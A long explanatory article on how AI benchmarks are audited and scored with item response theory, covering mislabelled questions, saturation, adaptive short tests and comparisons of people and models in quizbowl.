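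Audits that start from disagreements between models and the official answers have a similar weakness. They find questions where models were marked wrong, but miss those where a model's mistake matches a wrong official answer. This may be one reason why most of the models Zhai and colleagues tested did better on the repaired questions than on the revised exam as a whole. Zhai and colleagues work for Alibaba, which makes Qwen3-Max, one of the seven models compared. There is no obvious sign of favouritism, as Qwen3-Max's overall gain of 8.2 points was the third-smallest.

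Deleting questions is safer when the rule for choosing them treats all the competitors alike. CritPt v2, a set of 70 research problems in physics, has a hard subset that leaves out 30 of them. Seven leading models had each solved all 30 in all five attempts, so the deletion removes the same number of points from each of the seven and can't change their order. It could still help a model outside that group, which might have failed some of the deleted problems.

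Organisers can reduce the bias by setting the rules for disputed questions before they see the scores, and by checking the questions each leading system won as well as those it lost. Statistical methods can help them choose which questions to check, for example by flagging those that weak systems solve more often than strong ones. The experts who make the rulings shouldn't know which system would gain from them. Where possible, organisers should correct the answer line instead of deleting the question, as the *Jeopardy!* judges did when they accepted "endoscope". They should also publish both the original and the corrected scores, so that readers can see how much of a lead depends on the rulings.

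## Estimating difficulty and discrimination with item response theory

A question that weak systems answer correctly more often than strong ones is probably flawed. To find such questions among thousands, testers need to know how strong each system is, but they must judge this from answers to the same questions. Item response theory, which examiners also use for human tests such as the SAT, estimates each system's strength together with each question's difficulty and how well the question separates strong systems from weak ones.

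### From a table of answers to a curve

Item response theory estimates difficulty and discrimination from a table of right and wrong answers. Suppose six AI models, A to F, take a long test on which A does best and F worst. The table shows their answers to five of the questions, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong.

| Question | A | B | C | D | E | F | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Easy |
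| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Medium |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Hard |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Unrelated to the rest of the test |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Reversed |

The two-parameter version of IRT describes each row with a smooth curve. The chance that a model of ability θ answers correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

A question's difficulty, b, is the ability, θ, at which a model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. Its discrimination, a, measures how sharply that chance rises with ability around b. If b is 1 and a is 2, a model's chance is 12% at θ = 0, 50% at θ = 1 and 88% at θ = 2. If a is only 0.5, the chances are 38%, 50% and 62%, so one answer is weak evidence of whether the model's ability is 0 or 2. In the table, question 4's discrimination would be close to zero and question 5's would be negative.

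To fit the curves, software looks for the values of θ, a and b that make the observed table most likely. The likelihood of the table is the product, over every model and question, of P where the answer was right and 1 − P where it was wrong. One common method works in steps:

1. Give each model a starting ability that reflects its total score.
2. Hold the abilities fixed and find the a and b that best fit each question's row.
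3. Hold the questions fixed and find the ability that best fits each model's column.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, use a procedure of this kind and warn that it can stop at a solution that isn't the best one. Large tables also cause problems. In *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026) ran a standard IRT package on six benchmarks with answers from 2,211 models. The package failed to reach a solution on four of the benchmarks, while their own alternating method handled all six.

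The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding 5 to every ability and difficulty leaves the predicted chances unchanged, and so does doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every discrimination. Software therefore fixes the scale by convention, often by setting the models' average ability to 0 and their standard deviation to 1. An ability of 3 then means three standard deviations above the average of the models in that sample.

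Step 3 also shows how IRT scores differ from ordinary ones. With u as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the best-fitting ability is the θ at which

Σ a(u − P) = 0

The answers enter this equation only through the sum of a × u, so each right answer counts in proportion to the question's discrimination. If all the models take the same test, a right answer to a hard question counts as much as a right answer to an easy one with equal discrimination.

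The one-parameter version gives every question the same discrimination, so it ranks models exactly as the number of right answers does. The three-parameter version adds a floor, c, for lucky guesses:

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

On a question with four options, c is about 0.25. A model whose ability equals b then has a 62.5% chance of answering correctly, instead of 50%. A fourth parameter can set the maximum chance below 100%, for questions that even the strongest models sometimes get wrong.

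### Information and an exact definition of saturation

A question is useful for measuring a model if a small change in ability would noticeably change the model's chance of success, compared with the luck involved in a single answer. The slope of the two-parameter curve is aP(1 − P), and the variance of a right-or-wrong answer is P(1 − P). Information is the squared slope divided by the variance:

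I = (aP(1 − P))² / (P(1 − P)) = a²P(1 − P)

The information from a question reaches its maximum, a²/4, when the model's ability equals the question's difficulty. The information from separate questions adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total. The next table shows the effect for questions with a = 2 and b = 1.

| Model's ability | Chance of a right answer | Information per question | Standard error with 25 questions | Questions needed for a standard error of 0.20 |
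|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1.00 | 0.20 | 25 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.42 | 0.31 | 60 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.07 | 0.75 | 354 |

This gives saturation an exact meaning. Suppose testers want to rank two models whose abilities differ by δ. If the errors in the two estimates are independent, the better model comes out ahead 95% of the time when δ is at least 1.645 × √2, or 2.33, standard errors. A benchmark is therefore saturated at ability θ, for a gap of δ, when

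2.33 / √(total information at θ) > δ

The 25 questions above can reliably rank two models near an ability of 1 if their abilities differ by at least 0.47. Near an ability of 3, the difference must be about 1.75, so a test that works well for middling models is saturated for strong ones.

Akhtar and colleagues' saturation index compares the gap between the top scores with the error expected by chance. A small gap may mean that the models are about equally good or that the test carries too little information at their level, and the index can't distinguish between the two. Testers can do so by checking the test's information at that level, provided that the fitted curves are accurate.

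It also shows why reweighting can't help a test that has no hard questions left. A model with an ability of 3 has a 64% chance of answering all 25 questions correctly, and a model with an ability of 4 has a 94% chance. About 60% of the time both get full marks, and then every set of weights gives them the same score. The standard error of 0.75 understates the uncertainty in this case, because the likelihood for a model with full marks keeps rising as θ rises. The data therefore put no upper limit on the model's ability, and the software has to use an assumed one. Adding 25 new questions with a difficulty of 3 would bring the standard error at an ability of 3 back to 0.20.

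A question with high discrimination measures a narrow range of abilities very well but is nearly useless outside it. At an ability of 3, for example, a question with difficulty b = 1 and discrimination a = 2 provides 0.07 units of information, less than the 0.105 from a question with the same difficulty and a = 1. Testers should therefore choose questions by the information they provide at the ability levels of the models they want to compare.

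### IRT on a leaderboard

*Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory* (Lalor, Wu and Yu, 2016) introduced item response theory (IRT) to language processing, using people's answers to estimate the properties of questions. Researchers first fitted IRT to the answers of machine-learning models in 2019, according to *Comparing Test Sets with Item Response Theory* (Vania, Htut and colleagues, 2021). The IRT work that grew out of quizbowl research starts with *Evaluation Examples are not Equally Informative* (Rodriguez, Barrow and colleagues, 2021), a study of leaderboards. Pedro Rodriguez and Jordan Boyd-Graber worked on both the quizbowl research and the leaderboard study.

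The leaderboard study used SQuAD 2.0, a version of the reading benchmark in which some questions have no answer in the passage. It covered 161 systems and 11,873 questions, with about 1.9 million answers in total. To check that the curves described real behaviour, Rodriguez and colleagues hid 10% of the answers and predicted them from the rest. On their main measure, every version of IRT predicted the hidden answers better than simpler statistical methods did, including methods that used the wording of the questions.

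Rodriguez and colleagues then drew two separate samples of questions and ranked the systems on each, once by IRT and once by accuracy. The two IRT rankings agreed more closely than the two accuracy rankings, especially when the samples were small. They call the improvement modest, which is roughly what one would expect if IRT differs from accuracy mainly by giving some questions more weight than others.

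IRT also helped choose questions for ranking new systems. When only a few questions could be used, choosing those with high discrimination or high information gave a ranking closer to the final one than choosing at random. Choosing the hardest questions did worse than random selection because most systems fail them.

In a thought experiment from the same study, a third of a test's questions have difficulties between 0 and 1, a third between 2 and 3, and a third between 6 and 7. Ken, the champion, has an ability of 4. Rodriguez and colleagues argue that a challenger can't reliably beat Ken without an ability above 6, because no question has a difficulty between 3 and 6. This is true only if the questions discriminate sharply or the test is short. If every question has a discrimination of a = 1, a challenger with an ability of 5 would score about eight percentage points more than Ken on average,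 which is a decisive lead on a test of several thousand questions. With a = 4, the lead almost disappears.

### Reading the flags

To look for faulty questions, testers can sort them by discrimination and read the ones at the extremes.

| Estimated discrimination | Fault to look for | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Near zero | Vague wording or a wrong official answer | Every model is guessing, or the question tests a different skill from the rest |
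| Negative | A wrong official answer, or a grader that rejects the stronger models' wording | Strong models share a tempting mistake, which weak models sometimes avoid by luck |
| Very high | A shortcut that one group of models shares, or too few models for a stable estimate | The question depends on one thing that every model above a certain level knows |

Many versions of IRT force a to be zero or more, so a reversed question gets a value near zero, as vague questions do. Rodriguez and colleagues allowed negative values so that they could find bad questions.

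They read 60 questions, ten from each of six groups: those with the most negative discrimination, the discrimination closest to zero, and the highest discrimination, the easiest, the hardest, and those whose answers IRT had predicted badly. Faults were much more common among the questions with negative discrimination and those with bad predictions. One question with negative discrimination was officially labeled unanswerable, although the passage answered it.

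One question with high discrimination was about who the Normans teamed up with in Anatolia. The passage made both the Armenian state and Turkish forces look plausible, but only Turkish forces was correct. The question was sound and separated systems that read the passage carefully from those that didn't.

The same statistics don't show whether anything is wrong with a question, or what. Even when three of the researchers sorted the questions into correct, flawed and wrong, their agreement was only 0.344 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With ten questions in each group, the study shows where faults are likely but doesn't give a precise error rate.

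### A large audit in 2026

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used the same idea on a much larger scale, with 114 models and 20,986 questions from seven benchmarks. Three, GPQA Diamond and multiple-choice versions of the mathematics tests MATH and GSM8K, have factual questions with four options. The other four are preference benchmarks, in which a model must pick the best of several responses to a prompt.

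Land and Bikel first removed 1,685 questions on which every generative model gave the same answer, and 137 where the most popular answer was tied or invalid. They estimated the models' abilities from the 16,300 questions whose results broadly agreed with the rest of their subset. Then they fitted two curves to each question, one assuming that a strong enough model would always match the official answer and the other that it never would. They flagged the question if the second curve fitted better.

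This flagged 874 questions, or just under 5%. To check the flags, Land and Bikel had GPT-5.4 evaluate other models' arguments for and against each official answer. It classified 81% of the flagged questions as mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the others. Of the 200 most strongly flagged questions, excluding subjective ones, 95% were mislabelled.

These rates imply that the method missed about two-fifths of the faulty or subjective questions. It caught about 710, but 3% of the roughly 18,300 unflagged questions is another 550.

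Most of the evidence also concerns preference benchmarks, which accounted for 842 of the 874 flags. The other 32 came from more than 6,300 questions in the three factual benchmarks. The method flagged the highest share of questions, 32%, in the hard chat comparisons of RM-Bench, a preference benchmark. Each comparison paired a brief response, labeled as better, with a longer one that contained planted errors, and models often preferred the longer one. In another flagged preference question, about business etiquette in Japan, the response labeled as better claimed that women are expected to take the lead in meetings.

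Land and Bikel assumed that all the official answers in GPQA Diamond were right, because its questions are too specialised for a non-expert to judge. The method still flagged six of the 165 questions, including one that was among the 200 strongest flags. Under that assumption, all six would be false alarms. Weak models seemed to answer such questions almost at random while strong ones converged on a plausible wrong option, which produces the same falling curve as a wrong official answer. Some of the six may really be faulty, though. One asks which of four problems are the most common sources of hard-to-spot errors in genomics, which sounds like a matter of opinion.

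A simpler method, sorting questions by how often the ten strongest models disagreed with the official answer, did nearly as well as IRT. Of the top 200 questions it ranked, 91.5% were mislabelled. IRT's advantage, measured by the share of mislabelled questions among the top 100, also depended on the number of models.

| Models in the audit | Disagreement of the ten strongest | IRT method | Lead of the IRT method, in points |
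|---|---|---|---|
| 114 | 89.0% | 98.0% | 9.0 |
| 57 | 88.0% | 97.0% | 9.0 |
| 29 | 86.2% | 90.0% | 3.8 |
| 15 | 84.7% | 85.2% | 0.5 |
| 7 | 75.0% | 71.0% | −4.0 |

With 15 models or fewer, testers may as well count disagreements. (With seven models, the disagreement method uses all of them.)

GPT-5.4 was both the judge and one of the 114 models. Removing its answers from the fit left the ranking of questions almost unchanged, but this doesn't rule out mistakes common to strong models. If most of them share a misconception, the method will flag a correct official answer, and the judge may well agree with the flag. Land and Bikel therefore treat the flags as a list for people to review. Reading 874 questions takes less than a twentieth of the time it would take to read the full set.

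The flags also served as a test for contamination, since a model that has learned a benchmark's answers should also reproduce its mistakes. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a model trained to score other models' responses, agreed with the official answer on 78% of the flagged preference questions, while similar models averaged 38%. It may have seen the benchmark data in training, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to such benchmarks, but its answers alone aren't enough to tell which.

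### Shorter tests

Running a full benchmark can be expensive. *tinyBenchmarks* (Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024) cites a cost of more than $10,000 to run one model through HELM, a large collection of tests, in 2022. IRT can reduce the cost by identifying questions that would add little new information.

*tinyBenchmarks* replaces the 14,000 questions of MMLU with 100. It uses the answers of models that have already taken the whole test to fit a version of IRT that gives each model several abilities. It then groups questions with similar fitted properties into 100 clusters and picks the question closest to the centre of each. A new model answers only these 100, and each answer is weighted by the size of its cluster. The best version of the method also uses the fitted curves to predict the model's answers to the questions it didn't see.

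For newly released models, the estimated score differed from the full MMLU score by an average of 1.9 points. For a model that gets 80% right, a random sample of 100 questions would be off by about 3.2 points on average, and matching the 1.9-point error would take a random sample of about 280 questions. Needing fewer questions helps a developer who wants a rough score, but the estimate isn't accurate enough to rank leading models that are a point or two apart.

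A fixed short test also has to suit every model. Adaptive testing instead chooses each question using an estimate of the model's ability from its answers so far. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) fitted the two-parameter curves to 102 models' answers on six benchmarks. Fluid Benchmarking gives every model the same first question, estimates the model's ability, and then gives it the remaining question that is most informative at that ability. After a right answer, the next question is usually harder.

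Hofmann and colleagues tested this on versions of six language models saved at different points in training. They measured how far apart a version's ranks were on two benchmarks that test the same skill, and how much a model's score fluctuated from one version to the next. Lower is better for both. The comparison included metabench, another short test that uses IRT to select its questions.

| Method | Questions per benchmark | Difference in rank | Instability |
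|---|---|---|---|
| Random questions, scored by accuracy | 100 | 16.9 | 19.8 |
| Random questions, scored by IRT ability | 100 | 10.6 | 17.8 |
| tinyBenchmarks | 100 | 9.8 | 30.5 |
| metabench | 143 on average | 8.7 | 17.9 |
| Fluid Benchmarking | 100 | 8.7 | 6.1 |

Most of the improvement in ranks came from scoring models by ability instead of accuracy. Choosing questions adaptively accounted for most of the improvement in stability. The adaptive test and metabench ranked models equally well, but metabench used more questions. The instability of tinyBenchmarks supports an earlier complaint that IRT makes scores noisier, but the adaptive results suggest that the cause is using one fixed set of questions for very different models.

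Adaptive testing also avoided bad questions, since a question's information depends on the square of its discrimination, a. A random sample of 100 MMLU questions contained 0.75 mislabelled questions on average, while the adaptive selection contained 0.01. The test could also stop once its estimate was precise enough, which took about 20 questions for one model early in training and more than 80 midway through.

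These experiments suited adaptive testing unusually well because a model goes from near-random guessing to competence during training, and no fixed set of 100 questions could be right for that whole range. Leading models on a leaderboard are much closer in ability, so a fixed set of hard questions might work nearly as well for them as adaptive testing.

*How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) examined how well short tests rank pairs of models in the same order as the full test. A test often needed as many as 250 questions to rank similar models consistently, and at that length choosing questions at random was competitive with the existing specialised methods. With 25 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, more than half of the pairs of models with 8 billion parameters were unlikely to be ranked in the same order as on the full test. Short tests work best for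 telling apart models that differ a lot.

Hofmann and colleagues also report that adaptive testing delays saturation. During the last 30% of one model's training, its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, barely changed, but its estimated ability kept rising because HellaSwag still had questions that were hard for it. A model stronger than all 102 in the original sample would soon reach the questions that none of those had solved. IRT assigns all of these questions the same maximum difficulty, so it can't rank them until stronger models have attempted them. Hofmann and colleagues therefore recommend refitting the curves regularly, which also requires testers to keep old and new scores on one scale.

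### Few models and many relatives

Exam boards can try out a question on large numbers of students, but an AI benchmark may have thousands of questions and only tens or hundreds of models to try them on. Takayama and Shimizu point out that the precision of a question's difficulty and discrimination estimates depends mainly on the number of models, and that testing the same model repeatedly only improves the estimate of that model's chance of success.

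Difficulty estimates are least certain for the hardest questions, which matter for ranking the strongest models. The information about a question's difficulty comes from models whose ability is close to it, and few models are close to the hardest questions. With 100 models whose abilities follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the difficulty of a question with discrimination a = 2 would be about 0.15 at difficulty b = 1 and about 0.45 at b = 3, even if testers knew every ability and discrimination exactly.

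Many models are also closely related because they share a base model or training text. If ten versions of one model share a mistake, IRT counts it as ten pieces of evidence. Before their audit, Land and Bikel selected models so that no two had patterns of right and wrong answers with a correlation of 0.8 or more. Some remaining pairs still had correlations as high as 0.78, and Land and Bikel concede that they effectively had fewer than 114 independent test-takers.

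IRT assumes that once a model's ability is known, its answer to one question doesn't help predict its answer to another. The clues in a tossup violate this assumption badly, because a model that knows the answer at the second clue will usually still know it at the third. Treating the clues as independent questions would make the ability estimate look more precise than it is.

There is also a practical obstacle. IRT requires every model's result on every question, and often only a benchmark's organisers have these records.

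### One number for ability

The two-parameter curve implies that a stronger model has a better chance than a weaker one on every question with positive discrimination. Real models have strengths and weaknesses that a single ability score can't capture. In *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for these strengths and weaknesses in the results of 1,348 models on 5,761 questions from BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks.

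Two versions of Mistral 7B, a small open model, differed by only 17 right answers on the whole set. On questions that ask which edit of a name is humorous, one version did about 30 points better when the correct option was A, and the other did about 35 points better when it was C. Despite their similar totals, the two versions favoured different option letters, which has little to do with judging humour.

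Luo and colleagues extended IRT to estimate how much each model gained or lost depending on which answer was correct. For another pair of models, whose totals differed by 14, removing this part of the score moved their ranks hundreds of places in opposite directions, so a ranking can depend heavily on what testers decide to count. The adjusted ranking isn't necessarily the right one, because questions whose answer is "yes" may also differ in content from those whose answer is "no". The adjustment could therefore remove some real skill along with the habit of favoring one answer.

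Adding more abilities to the formula doesn't always help. Hofmann and colleagues tried it for their adaptive tests and got worse results than with one ability per benchmark.

### What discrimination measures

A question has high discrimination when the models that do well on the rest of the test also do well on it. If the rest of the test measures the wrong thing, discrimination does too. Suppose that 80 of 100 questions reward pattern matching and 20 require a model to use the facts. The models that are best at pattern matching will get the highest ability estimates, and the 20 better questions may get discriminations near zero or below. A tester who deleted every question with low discrimination would then remove the only questions that worked. Adversarially written questions are especially likely to get low values, because they are designed to defeat strategies that work on other questions.

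Even for established benchmarks, it is unclear what a fitted ability represents. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. With the standard statistical method, one factor dominated the scores, and it appeared to be a proxy for model size. This doesn't make the scores meaningless, since larger models are usually more capable, but a question can discriminate well simply because large models get it right, regardless of which skill its author meant to test.

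A language model would save time if it could predict a new question's discrimination before anyone had answered it, but the 42 models tested in *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this poorly. Each model, using four different prompts, predicted the discrimination of 793 reading questions from Cambridge English exams, for which the researchers had values from real students. Within each exam level, the median rank correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.012, which is practically no relationship. The best of the 168 combinations of model and prompt reached 0.172, but some of that is probably luck, since it was picked out after the results were known.

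Chen and colleagues got better results from the models' answers than from their judgments of the questions. They had all the models take the exams, calculated each question's discrimination from the right and wrong answers, and compared it with the value for students. The correlation rose to 0.231, still far too low to replace a trial with students. They didn't test whether a model could predict how well questions discriminate among other models. For now, to measure a question's discrimination, testers have to collect answers from the kind of test-takers they intend to rank.

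## Comparing people and models on the same questions

To compare people with models, testers need answers from both. The most useful questions are those that people get right and models get wrong.

### What a human lead shows

If every model fails a question but a person who hasn't seen the official answer gives the same one, the question is much less likely to be faulty. The earlier example of adversarial filtering ended with 19 sound questions and five with wrong official answers. Suppose a knowledgeable player matches the official answer on 80% of the sound questions and 5% of the faulty ones. If the organisers keep only the questions where the player's answer matches, they keep on average about 15 sound questions and 0.25 faulty ones. The faulty share falls from 21% to less than 2%.

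But a question can be badly worded even if the player answers it correctly. *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (2026) compares chatbots with 267 first-year physics students. On one question, 87% of the students were right, but GPT-5.2 chose a wrong option in 97% of its attempts. The cause was a flaw in the English translation given to the model, so the gap is weak evidence about the model's knowledge of physics.

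Ambiguity can produce a similar gap. In an example from Sung and colleagues, people correctly answered a question about the colour of the sky in Ivan Aivazovsky's painting *The Ninth Wave* 66.7% of the time, compared with 8.3% for models. The official answer is orange, but the sky has several colours.

A figure like 66.7% can also come from very few people. It could be two right answers out of three, for which the exact 95% confidence interval runs from 9% to 99%. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemistry and biology tests of AI models, therefore asks developers to state how many people took part, what qualifications they had and how the testers recruited them.

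### AdvScore step by step

A question's success rate doesn't show who answered it correctly. A question about the capital of Georgia, which could mean the state or the country, may have the same success rate as a hard but clear question about who founded Tbilisi. Stronger players do better on the clear question, while ability makes little difference on the ambiguous one. Sung and colleagues designed their measure, AdvScore, to use this difference. They first fit the two-parameter IRT model to the answers of people and AI models together, which puts the abilities of both on one scale.

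The first step is the margin. Take the people whose ability is above the human average and the models whose ability is above the model average, and call the two groups' mean abilities θ_H and θ_M. If P(θ) is a question's fitted curve, the margin is

μ = P(θ_H) − P(θ_M)

The second step discounts the margin for disagreement among experts, defined as people at least one standard deviation above the human average. The fitted curve gives each expert's chance of answering correctly, and δ is the average distance of these chances from their mean. AdvScore divides the margin by 1 + δ.

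The last step is a bonus for discrimination, based on the question's total information across all levels of ability. At any one level, information is a times the slope of the curve. Adding up the slope over the whole scale gives the curve's total rise, which is 1, because P climbs from 0 to 1. The total information is therefore simply a, and the bonus is

κ = 1 − exp(−a)

AdvScore = μ(1 + κ) / (1 + δ)

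Suppose a question has a = 2 and b = 1, θ_H is 1.5 and θ_M is 0.5, and there are two experts with abilities of 2 and 3. The skilled people have a 73% chance of answering correctly and the skilled models 27%, so the margin is 0.46. The experts' chances are 88% and 98%, which makes δ 0.05. The bonus κ is 0.86, and the score is 0.82. If a were 0.5, the score would be 0.16. Most of that drop comes from the margin, which shrinks to 0.12, so discrimination affects AdvScore through the margin as well as through κ.

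The discount doesn't penalize ambiguous questions as intended. When an ambiguous question's discrimination parameter *a* is near zero, the fitted curve is flat, every expert has nearly the same chance, and δ is close to zero. The discount is largest when a question discriminates sharply at about the experts' level. In the five Bamboogle examples that Sung and colleagues give, δ rises in the same order as κ. Ambiguous questions still tend to score low because a flat curve leaves almost no margin.

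### The 2024 comparison

Sung and colleagues calculated AdvScore for four datasets, using ten models released up to 2024. TrickMe contains the quizbowl questions that Wallace and colleagues collected. FM2 contains claims to judge true or false, and Bamboogle contains two-step questions, such as one asking for the capital of the second-largest US state.

| Dataset | Margin, μ | Discount, δ | Bonus, κ | Discrimination implied by κ | AdvScore |
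|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvQA | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.93 | 2.7 | 0.31 |
| TrickMe | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.56 | 0.8 | 0.13 |
| FM2 | −0.05 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.2 | −0.07 |
| Bamboogle | −0.12 | 0.11 | 0.93 | 2.7 | −0.21 |

(The text of the paper gives TrickMe a margin of 0.13, but only the table's 0.09 fits its score.)

AdvQA and Bamboogle discriminate equally well, but skilled people do better than skilled models on AdvQA and worse on Bamboogle. The bonus multiplies the margin, so it makes Bamboogle's negative score more negative.

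AdvQA's human answers came partly from eight teams of trivia experts, while all of Bamboogle's came from 165 crowdworkers. When asked who directed the highest-grossing film, one person replied "No idea", while GPT-4 correctly answered James Cameron. "Skilled" in AdvScore only means above average for the group, so Bamboogle's −0.21 shows that models beat the better crowdworkers, but trivia experts might have done better. AdvQA also had an advantage because its writers were competing for prizes based on AdvScore.

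Sung and colleagues conclude that common sense and everyday subjects are hardest for models. Their example question asks which play you get by subtracting four from a group that includes Barnard and Smith. These are two of the Seven Sisters colleges, so the answer is *Three Sisters*. They call the question's score of 0.27 notably high, but it is below AdvQA's average, and only eight of the 182 questions relied on common sense.

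### Why every margin has the same sign

AdvScore has a deeper limitation, which is that it can't give people the better chance on some questions and models the better chance on others. Each test-taker has one ability, and the fitting method keeps every question's discrimination positive, so the chance of a correct answer always rises with ability. Whichever group has the higher ability (θ_H for people, θ_M for models) therefore has the better chance on every question, and only the size of its advantage varies.

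Sung and colleagues plot a separate set of abilities for each dataset, which suggests that they fitted the datasets separately. This would explain how AdvQA can have a positive score and Bamboogle a negative one. It also means that the sign describes the dataset as a whole. They report that every AdvQA question had a positive score, but this follows from the method once people are ahead overall, and isn't evidence that each question is adversarial. (One FM2 example has a slightly positive margin, which a single fit wouldn't allow. The paper also prints two different margins for the same AdvQA question, so its examples probably come from more than one fit.)

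The effect is clearest on questions that go against the trend. One Bamboogle question asks for the founding year of the university where plutonium was discovered. People answered correctly 45.2% of the time and models 16.7%, but the question's AdvScore is −0.365. The published δ and κ imply a margin of about −0.21, which means the fitted curve puts models about 21 points ahead, even though people scored more than 28 points higher.

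Sung and colleagues present such cases as evidence that raw success rates mislead. With so few models, the raw gap could be luck, but the margin would be negative even if a thousand models had answered. Adversarial writers look for questions that reverse the usual ranking of people and models, and this version of IRT can't represent such questions.

Allowing negative discrimination wouldn't solve the problem, because the curve would then imply that weak players do better on the question than strong ones. A more direct approach is to check for differential item functioning, which means that test-takers from two groups have different chances of getting a question right even when their fitted abilities are equal. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) applies this check to groups of models, such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Testers could do the same with people and models if the two groups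 overlap in ability and enough questions work the same way for both to put them on a common scale.

### Several abilities instead of one

Gor, Daumé and colleagues (2024), in *Do great minds think alike?*, took a different approach and gave each test-taker five abilities. Their method, CAIMIRA, also gives each question five difficulties, dₖ, and five relevances, rₖ, which add up to 1 and show how much each ability matters. For a test-taker with abilities θₖ, the chance of a correct answer is

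P = 1 / (1 + exp(−Σ rₖ(θₖ − dₖ)))

In a version with two abilities, suppose a person has abilities of 2 and 0, a model has abilities of 0 and 2, and both difficulties are 0. On a question with relevances of 0.9 and 0.1, the person has an 86% chance of answering correctly and the model has a 55% chance. Swapping the relevances swaps these chances, so one fit can contain some questions that favour people and others that favour models.

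CAIMIRA calculates relevance and difficulty from the question's text, its answer and a summary of the answer's Wikipedia page, so it can make predictions about a question nobody has attempted. But it lacks the separate discrimination value that helps testers find faulty questions.

The data came from 155 quizbowl players on a practice website and about 70 AI systems, from search programs to GPT-4-Turbo. Each tossup produced several entries, one with the first clue, one with the first two, and so on, 3,042 in total. Only five of the players had answered more than 1,500 questions, so Gor and colleagues combined players of similar skill into 20 "human agents" of one, five, ten or fifteen people. When several members of a group had answered the same question, the majority decided.

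The fit produces the five abilities as unlabeled numbers, so Gor and colleagues named each one by looking at the questions for which it mattered most.

| Kind of question | Example or description | Who did well |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect description | Tells of fictional events and characters without naming them | People, while most AI systems struggled |
| History and events | A man killed by a crossbow bolt while besieging a castle (Richard I) | The largest language models, which often beat people |
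| Scientific facts | Concepts from a scientific field | People and the largest language models |
| Cultural records | Who wrote, composed or painted something well known | Nearly everyone, as these were fairly easy |
| Complex sentences | Popular events, described in long sentences with unusual terms | Search programs, while many language models struggled |

People led on indirect descriptions partly because they were grouped. Gor and colleagues say that GPT-4-Turbo matched individual people on hard questions of this kind, and a group's majority vote can be right more often than its individual members. If five players are each right 60% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority is right 68% of the time. The models may also have had an advantage, because the questions have been public since 2011 and could have been in their training data.

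A similar pattern appeared in QANTA's 2025 matches. In Maryland Today's *Humans and AI Join Forces*, Yoo Yeon Sung, one of the researchers, says that AI is good at recalling information when a question contains many names and places but has difficulty with indirect descriptions.

### Where the contest stands

QANTA's programs have played against people since 2015, according to QANTA's *Competitions*. People won a mixed tournament at the University of Maryland at the end of 2018. In May 2019, a team of four *Jeopardy!* champions beat the system 190 points to 160, and one of the champions told Carroll that people would have won perhaps 60% of such matches.

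By 2024 the best model usually won. Across the three sites in QANTA's results, GPT-4o won 14 of 18 games, GPT-4 won 9 of 18 and Mistral won 3 of 20. The strongest human teams could still compete. Goon Squad, the winner of the online event, won nine of its ten games, including three against models.

The 2025 competition put people and AI systems on the same teams, and QANTA kept this format in 2026. That year, the system built by Das and Provath had a 71.1% win rate on tossups, but only against recorded human buzzes. Recorded players can't become more cautious or change tactics against a strong opponent.

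Carroll gives figures of about 70% for the AI system and 55% for people. This fits the view of Jordan Boyd-Graber, who runs the project, that computers now answer more accurately than skilled players. He reports that computers are catching up even on adversarial questions. The article doesn't describe the people or the questions in detail, so the 15-point gap is only a rough guide. The AI systems in the 2025 competition used models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the leading models of late 2026 would probably beat people by more.

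People stayed ahead of models for longer on questions about audio. *AUDITA* (Kabir, Kurdydyk and colleagues, 2026) collected 9,690 questions about audio clips, mostly from quizzes. People from online trivia communities answered 32.1% correctly, while the 18 models averaged less than 9%. Sixteen of the models were small or medium-sized open models, and the other two were GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the average is weak evidence of how well the best current systems would do.

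On the multiple-choice questions, people scored 60.2% and the models 15.7%, which is below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Poor hearing alone wouldn't normally push a model below chance. Some models may have given answers that didn't fit the format, or the wrong options may have been especially misleading.

### What people add to a team

Once models are known to outscore people, another head-to-head contest mostly confirms it. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) instead used the 2025 competition to study whether people could tell when to rely on a model. Twenty-three experienced players formed nine teams and played 24 games. Before each round, every team drafted two of 16 AI agents, which it knew only by nicknames.

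The agents could buzz on their own on tossups unless the team muted them for the rest of the game. On each part of a bonus, the people first agreed on an answer without help. They then saw both agents' answers, confidence scores and explanations, and gave a final answer. Recording the first answer lets researchers see what the advice changed.

| Answer to a bonus part | Correct |
|---|---|
| People before seeing the AI answers | 42.8% |
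| One of the two agents, picked at random | 59.4% |
| The better of the two agents, picked with hindsight | 77.6% |
| Anyone on the team, person or agent | 81.2% |
| The team's final answer | 81.7% |

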